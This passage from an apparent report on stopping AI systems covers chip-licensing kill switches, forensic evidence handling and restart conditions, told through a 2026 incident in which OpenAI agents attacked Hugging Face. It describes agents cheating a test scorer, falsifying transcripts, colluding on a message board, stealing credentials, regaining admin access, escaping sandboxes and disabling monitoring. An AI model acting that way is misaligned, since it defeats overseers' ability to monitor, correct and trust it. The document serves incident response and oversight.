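Authorities could avoid the problem of breakers and backup power by building the control into the chips. A licensed chip would run at full speed only while it had a valid, regularly renewed permit. RAND researchers described a version called offline licensing in 2024. It was meant mainly to enforce export controls, but it could also stop a hall whose operator refused to act.

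Each chip leaves the factory with a unique identity and a copy of the licensing body's public key, a number that lets it check signatures but not create them. The licensing body signs a short message allowing chip number 4,217, for example, to run for another 24 hours. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the message is meant for it and hasn't been used before, and starts counting down. It can count its own processor cycles, since an operator could tamper with an outside clock. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops or becomes very slow, even if no one has entered the building and the backup generators are still running.

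A chip that loses contact with the licensing body keeps working until its licence expires. If each chip renews when half its licence term is left, the length of the term determines both how quickly a refusal to renew takes effect and how long the chips can keep working during an outage at the licensing body.

| Length of licence | Outage that every chip can survive | Time until a chip stops after a refusal |
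|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 to 30 days |

A 24-hour licence would be much too slow to prevent a terabyte of weights from leaving over a fast connection. A direct order to stop would be quicker, but whoever controls the building's network could block it. Licences are more useful against an operator that defies an order for days than against an agent escaping now. They would also stop chips that nobody has located, which a power cut cannot do.

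The signing key is an obvious target for theft, because a thief who had it could issue permits for any chip and disable the off switch without any visible sign. One defence is to split the key among five organisations and require three of them to sign each permit. A thief would then have to steal three shares, and healthy chips would lose their permits only if three organisations refused to sign. Requiring fewer signatures would make permits harder to block but easier to forge. If two were enough, it would take four refusals to block a permit, but a thief could forge one with two stolen shares.

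A fault or an attack could also disable chips on a huge scale. If the licensing body went offline for longer than the chips could run without a new permit, a million idle chips at $2 an hour each would cost their owners $2 million an hour, not counting losses to the hospitals and banks that relied on them. Staggering the permits' expiry times would at least spread out the loss and the shock to the grid. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued in 2025 that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips that foreign buyers trust, but he is right that a single control over so many machines would attract attackers.

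Political abuse is probably harder to prevent than theft. A government that controlled the licences could threaten a domestic company, or a foreign country that had bought the chips. Buyers abroad would have good reason to choose chips without the mechanism, so it would be missing where officials might need it most. Sharing the key among several countries would reduce the danger, but those countries would then have to agree during an emergency. Most chips already in use lack the necessary hardware or firmware protections, so licences would cover only part of the world's AI computing for years.

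The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a wider version of this capacity. Its "Off Switch" would require governments to know where advanced chips are and gather them in monitored data centres. A register of those chips would solve the location problem in the Brown white paper for every chip listed. MIRI's larger aim is an international halt, which many supporters of an emergency switch would reject. But a government could keep a register of chips and sites, and a tested way to stop each one, without agreeing in advance to halt anything. The hard part is getting rival states to accept the same inspections, since a hidden site in one country could run a model that all the others had shut down.

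### When copies run on many machines

If an agent has copied itself to thousands of computers with different owners, no court order or utility can reach them all. RAND published two reports on this problem in 2025. Elika Somani and colleagues cover emergency preparedness and response, and Colgan and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from that report. Michael Vermeer examines what governments could try worldwide if containment had already failed.

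Vermeer considers three measures. Governments could shut down the global internet. They could release specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Or they could set off nuclear weapons high above the earth to produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power lines over a very wide area. He concludes that all three might be ineffective and that they risk enormous collateral damage.

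Shutting down the internet might stop the copies from communicating, but each would keep running on its own machine. The internet's designers built it to route around failures, and thousands of companies in many countries would have to act together to shut it down. Doing so would also disrupt payments, hospitals, deliveries and the channels officials would need to coordinate the response and send out repairs. A partial shutdown would do less damage but leave more routes open.

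A program designed to hunt down a rogue AI system would cause less harm at the start, but it would have to spread through other people's computers without permission, much like the rogue system itself. Its makers would need to be confident that they could stop it. The rogue system might also capture or imitate the program.

The electromagnetic pulse is the worst of the three options. It would damage the electricity supply and the machines that keep people alive, yet some shielded computers could survive and keep running a copy of the AI. Another nuclear power might also mistake the launch for an attack. Using the pulse could make sense only if the alternative were close to extinction and the pulse were likely to work, and nobody could be confident of either during the emergency.

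Ordinary methods would be better for almost any outbreak smaller than that. Computer-security teams already remove malicious programs from large numbers of machines by seizing the servers that control them, fixing the flaw that lets them in and asking network companies to block their traffic. This takes days or weeks and rarely reaches every machine. A full copy of a large model needs much more powerful hardware than an ordinary malicious program, so the owners of large computing clusters could search their machines first. This would help less if a smaller version of the model could run on cheaper machines.

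## Preserving evidence, forensic analysis and restart

Cutting the power stops an agent on the affected machines but destroys part of the record of what it did. Volatile memory loses its contents almost at once, including the chips' working memory, which holds the requests the model is processing. Leaving the machines on keeps that evidence, but a running system can do more damage or alter the record. An operator can avoid most of this conflict by continuously copying the important records out of the hall.

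### What disappears first

RFC 3227 (2002), which Dominique Brezinski and Tom Killalea wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force, tells investigators to collect evidence in the "order of volatility", starting with whatever will vanish soonest. The list begins with the processor's registers and cache, then memory and the tables of running programs and connections. Temporary files and disks come next, followed by logs on other machines, the network's layout and archived backups. Applied to a hall that runs AI agents, the order looks like this:

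| Evidence | How long it normally lasts | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in progress in the GPUs' memory | Seconds to minutes | Gone |
| Running programs, open connections and keys in a server's memory | Until the program ends | Gone |
| Temporary files | Often until the next restart | Gone if they were in memory |
| Disks and saved snapshots | Until something overwrites them | Kept, but encrypted disks need their keys |
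| Logs on machines elsewhere | Weeks or months | Kept, up to the last entry sent |
| Wiring plans, machine lists and backups | Months or years | Kept |

RFC 3227 advises against shutting a machine down before evidence collection is complete, partly because an attacker may have changed the shutdown routine so that it wipes evidence. This is good advice when the attacker has already done most of the harm, but bad advice when an AI agent is still escaping, because collecting all the evidence from a large data hall could take hours.

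The US standards institute NIST leaves more room for judgement. Its current guidance, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), asks organisations to collect and preserve incident data so that investigators can show where each item came from and that nobody has changed it. The 2012 edition listed evidence preservation, potential damage and service availability among the factors to weigh when choosing how to contain an incident. The order of volatility is best used to decide what staff collect first in the time they have, and shouldn't determine how long they leave a dangerous system running.

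If the operator has saved each request and output, including the model's reasoning, losing the GPUs' memory destroys little evidence. Much of that memory holds the model's weights, which are also in storage. Most of the rest holds intermediate results that the model computed from the text it was processing, and engineers can largely recompute these from the same text and weights. The exception is when an agent may have altered the inference server, because the altered code might exist only in memory.

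### Isolate, snapshot, cut, seal

A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Pause the suspect virtual machines and block their network access at the same moment.
2. Take snapshots of memory, up to a time limit set in advance.
3. Cut the power if the danger remains.
4. Seal the disks and logs.

The pause belongs in the first step because a paused program can't react to losing its network connection. RFC 3227 warns of "deadman switches", programs that wipe evidence when they are disconnected from the network.

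Staff should snapshot the harness first. At 2 gigabytes a second, saving a virtual machine with 64 gigabytes of memory takes 32 seconds. An inference server with 2 terabytes of memory would take about 17 minutes and probably yield less evidence. Staff should continue taking snapshots only while independent instruments, such as the counters on a separately managed network switch, show that the isolation is holding. If it isn't, they should cut the power immediately.

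Sealing means that nobody works on the originals. Staff copy each disk through a device that blocks writing to it, then compute a digest of the copy, a short number that changes if even one character of the contents changes. Staff also record who handled each disk and switch off the automatic deletion of old logs, including logs held by a cloud provider or another company. OpenAI did part of this on 5 July 2026. It writes in its technical report that it preserved the compromised server's storage when it took the server offline, so it could later date messages that agents had left there in May.

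### Copying logs before an emergency

The best way to protect evidence is to store logs in another building, on a system with its own power, administrators and passwords. Each server sends log entries there as it creates them. The system accepts new entries but prevents anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting old ones for a fixed period. If entries arrive within two seconds, an immediate power cut loses only about the last two seconds of the record.

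A text record of what agents read and write takes little storage. A thousand agents that each handle 4 kilobytes a second produce about 350 gigabytes a day, so a month's record fits on a few disks.

Such a store also makes it easier to justify cutting the power. In the earlier example, a $5 million power cut was worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeded 1 per cent, but the $5 million didn't include the cost of lost evidence. Suppose the hall stays shut for three more days while investigators try to fill gaps in the record, at $4.8 million a day in idle chips. The power cut then costs $19.4 million, and the threshold rises to 3.9 per cent. If the logs are safe elsewhere, the threshold falls back towards 1 per cent.

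An agent that steals a server's credentials could send false entries to the store. This is a realistic danger, because OpenAI's agents read credentials for its monitoring tool's sensors on 19 July. Each server should therefore have permission only to add entries, and it should number them so that gaps are visible. The operator also has to decide in advance what to log, because it cannot recover entries that were never written.

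### Five questions and their evidence

Before a restart, investigators have to establish what ran, what it did, what it reached, whether copies or credentials survive, and why it acted as it did. Each question has its own main source of evidence, which they need to check against evidence stored where the agent couldn't reach it.

| Question | Main evidence | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| What ran? | Hypervisor and control-plane logs | Requests received by the inference servers, and power readings |
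| What did it do? | Agent transcripts, including tool calls | Logs of the systems it acted on |
| What did it reach? | Network flow records | Other companies' login records |
| Do copies or credentials survive? | Records of access to weights, and of each credential's issue and use | Total outbound traffic, and a search for models nobody listed |
| Why did it act so? | The model's reasoning, its instructions and its training records | Repeating the task under changed conditions |

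A transcript is the full record of one agent's run: what it read, its reasoning, its tool calls (requests for the harness to carry out actions) and their results. A network flow record shows which two machines connected, when, and how much data they exchanged, but not the contents.

The question about surviving copies is the hardest because investigators must show that none exist. They can sometimes answer it from flow records. If a model's weights take up 250 gigabytes when compressed, and only 40 gigabytes left the building during the incident, no complete copy went out over the network. But the investigators have to choose the right period. OpenAI traced the first file that its agents left on the shared server to 20 April, three months before it identified them as the attackers. Over those three months, an agent could have sent out 250 gigabytes at about a quarter of a megabit a second,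 which could easily go unnoticed in ordinary traffic. OpenAI has not reported that this happened.

Investigators can test what contributed to the behaviour by changing one condition at a time and seeing whether it returns. OpenAI did this with ExploitGym, the security test its agents were taking in July, by measuring how readily a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during the test. Such attacks could become more than 100 times less likely when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT's users get. This is fairly strong evidence that the research set-up contributed, although OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary.

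Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recommends separating claims about what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed. This separation helps with any incident because each claim rests on different records.

### When the records are false

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examined the July transcripts for OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 7 per cent of the transcripts, at least 96, contained falsified tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

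All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot. The technique was also limited because setting it up required steps that stayed visible in the transcript. But they can't rule out that they missed subtler cases.

In every case the reviewers saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, because they believed the scorer would check them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they had already worked out.

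OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. But Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, or if the log accurately copied a result that was already false. OpenAI doesn't say which is the case. Either way, an investigator who relies on the transcript alone is misled.

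A record the agent can't alter can expose a falsified transcript. Suppose a transcript shows an agent printing one word at 14:02, but the network switch recorded 300 megabytes leaving that machine in the same minute. The agent could have changed the result in the transcript but not the count on the switch. Comparing the two records works only if their clocks agree, so operators should synchronise and check them before an emergency.

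Evidence can also mislead without any attempt to deceive. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security-training institute SANS, describes Hugging Face's responders working through more than 17,000 events mixed with agents' monologues and test code. Some of the code looked just like a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence. The team couldn't tell which pieces were real, so it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee helped write a post-mortem of the attack for security chiefs and admits he is not neutral about it, but he argues convincingly that rebuilding can be quicker and safer than working out which traces an agent invented.

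### Recovering the July record

Three groups investigated the attack, each starting with a different part of the record. Hugging Face had its own platform logs. While stopping the intrusion, its staff also retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. According to the company's 27 July timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they matched the two sets of logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which they grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

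Hugging Face used this record mainly to determine how far the damage extended. The agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. They had also read an internal database, but the company found no sign that they had written to it and used network flow records to rule out bulk copying. The digests of the company's published software matched the expected values, so nobody had replaced it with an altered version.

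OpenAI had the machines the agents ran on, the agents' transcripts and their training history. It also found files agents had stored in an account on another company's service, including the stolen credentials that connected the two investigations. It brought in outside advisers to validate key findings and suggest improvements. One adviser, CrowdStrike, worked as an expert for OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI's report doesn't set out CrowdStrike's conclusions separately, so readers can't tell which findings the firm checked or whether it disagreed with any.

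Wijk and colleagues had the least time but unusually detailed evidence. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine researchers in some depth, and received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The reassembled entries amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents.

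To test whether the transcripts were complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. An operator could run the same test on its own logs, since the test requires only two records that should agree.

None of the three investigations was fully independent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's account. METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions and could remove non-public information from the text. The reviewers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One removal they noted concerned how the main model was trained and used, which bears directly on the cause.

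### Analysing the evidence with AI

There was too much material to read by hand in the time available, so Hugging Face used AI models. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It says the analysis took hours instead of days.

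The agents had disguised much of the data they moved. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, such as passwords and keys, that Hugging Face identified after decoding the disguised data. An operator that replaced only the credentials that search found would have left most of the exposed ones in use.

METR and Redwood used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the agents' transcripts. They spent about $400,000 of free computing credit on it, and its reports ran to well over a thousand pages. They checked samples by hand but had to trust it for much of the rest. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They also couldn't rule out that it had lied to them, though they saw no specific case.

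A model from a different developer would be better for at least part of such a review, because it is less likely to share the suspect model's tendencies. Cost is not a reason to skip this second review, since two hours of idle chips cost $400,000 in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip hall. But the operator has to choose and test the second model before an emergency, or the operator may find, as Hugging Face did, that the model refuses the work.

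### Where the accounts differ

The investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI also describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had learned to generate the answers within hours of finding each other. They say the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could pass off those answers as legitimate.

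The second explanation has better evidence, because Hugging Face could see only what the agents did, while Wijk and colleagues could read their reasoning. Which explanation is right also affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that already had them. Clear rules on scoring, or the removal of impossible tasks, might have helped more.

Both OpenAI and the outside reviewers blame those tasks. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, which would be at least 269, more than the 198 that no model has solved. If they are right, models have received credit for some tasks that had no legitimate solution, which would be worth checking before anyone trusts the scores.

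Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Their reasoning therefore doesn't support the idea that they misunderstood the rules. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part.

OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. It found runs that had rewarded models for cheating or for probing the systems around them, which made both more likely later. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, because the outside review didn't cover how the behaviour arose or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR had asked for independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes address the root cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

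The accounts also differ slightly on Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change to it that never reached the company's products. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes. The two accounts are consistent if the review looked only for changes that were still there, since the agents' version had been deleted.

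### What nobody could recover

Hugging Face's count of 17,600 includes only the actions it could recover, and it decoded most but not all of the agents' disguised data. Wijk and colleagues could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified on the message board. Most of their transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' containers had reset, and some transcripts ended early. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to estimate them. The data include only part of the information that agents exchanged through other channels.

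At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them, but couldn't identify it. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Something at OpenAI may have accidentally interrupted the attack a week before anyone there knew about it.

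OpenAI's timeline has a similar gap. It records that machines and storage created by agents were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, but the report doesn't specify who deleted them. If the agents did, they removed evidence while staff were still investigating the alert, which is another reason to send logs elsewhere as soon as a machine writes them. Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

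### Conditions for a restart

A restart brings back what the shutdown removed, including the danger if its cause is still there, so the operator needs to meet five conditions before restarting.

Staff should rebuild the machines from trusted copies. They can trust a copy if it was made before the agent's first known activity and its digest matches a record the agent couldn't reach. Responders can easily put the date of that first activity too late. In early July, OpenAI's responders knew of a compromise that was about a week old, but agents had been leaving files on the server since April, so a backup from June could have restored those files. A post-mortem from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends "immutable" infrastructure, which staff replace as a whole instead of repairing.

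Staff also have to replace credentials, including the keys that create other credentials. On 19 July, agents from a second OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to make themselves administrators again. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts wouldn't have prevented this. After replacing the stolen credentials, Hugging Face began replacing others as a precaution, which is safer when the list of stolen credentials may be incomplete.

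Checking the weights means testing whether the file has changed and whether the model itself is part of the problem. A digest shows only whether the file has changed, and computing one for a one-terabyte model takes about eight minutes at 2 gigabytes a second. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board existed. The model could have learned the habit in training, even if its weights were exactly as OpenAI had saved them. That is a good reason to lock away the whole family of models, as OpenAI did.

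The restart of 7 July failed because OpenAI hadn't fixed the cause. It had blocked the weaknesses it knew about but hadn't dealt with the agents' tendency to look for new ones, and they found one within hours.

A smaller restart could have revealed this with less risk. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the new experiments. If there were 30,000, about 4 per cent joined the message board. A trial with 100 agents would have had a 98 per cent chance of including at least one that would join, if each acted independently. The real chance would have been lower, because many agents joined only after finding messages from others. Even so, a day's delay for a closely monitored trial is minor compared with the harm of a second incident.

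Finally, two named people have to sign a statement approving the restart. One could be the head of security, who confirms that the machines and credentials are clean. The other could be the head of safety, who confirms that somebody has explained the agent's behaviour and tested the remedy. Neither should be responsible for the stopped run's schedule. The statement should list the open questions and the limits that apply until somebody answers them. For example, if nobody knows whether a credential survives, the system can restart without any outside connection.

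OpenAI's technical report doesn't name anyone who may approve a restart. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. For the models involved in the July incident, OpenAI decides on each workload separately, and it didn't automatically approve even lower-risk security tests.

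### The pauses of August and September 2026

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

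Anthropic also stopped some work after its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its post of 31 August, describes halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The wording suggests the training pause was temporary, but it is unclear whether the external evaluations have restarted.

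OpenAI's second pause followed the incident of 20 September and lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At the earlier example's $4.8 million a day, 11 days of idle chips would cost about $53 million, though OpenAI could have used some of the chips for other work.

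This restart was much more careful than the one in July. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI cut the training environment off from the internet and then had teams of its own agents try to break out. Agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. Before resuming training, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

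That last claim doesn't rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, and it depends on monitors that outsiders had reason to doubt. On 22 October METR and Redwood disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

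In October, two OpenAI agents disabled monitoring within a week of the restart. Both were doing ordinary software work, so neither case is evidence that the new training environment failed. But an operator that restarts because it trusts its monitors should first have an outsider try to disable them, then try again after the repairs.
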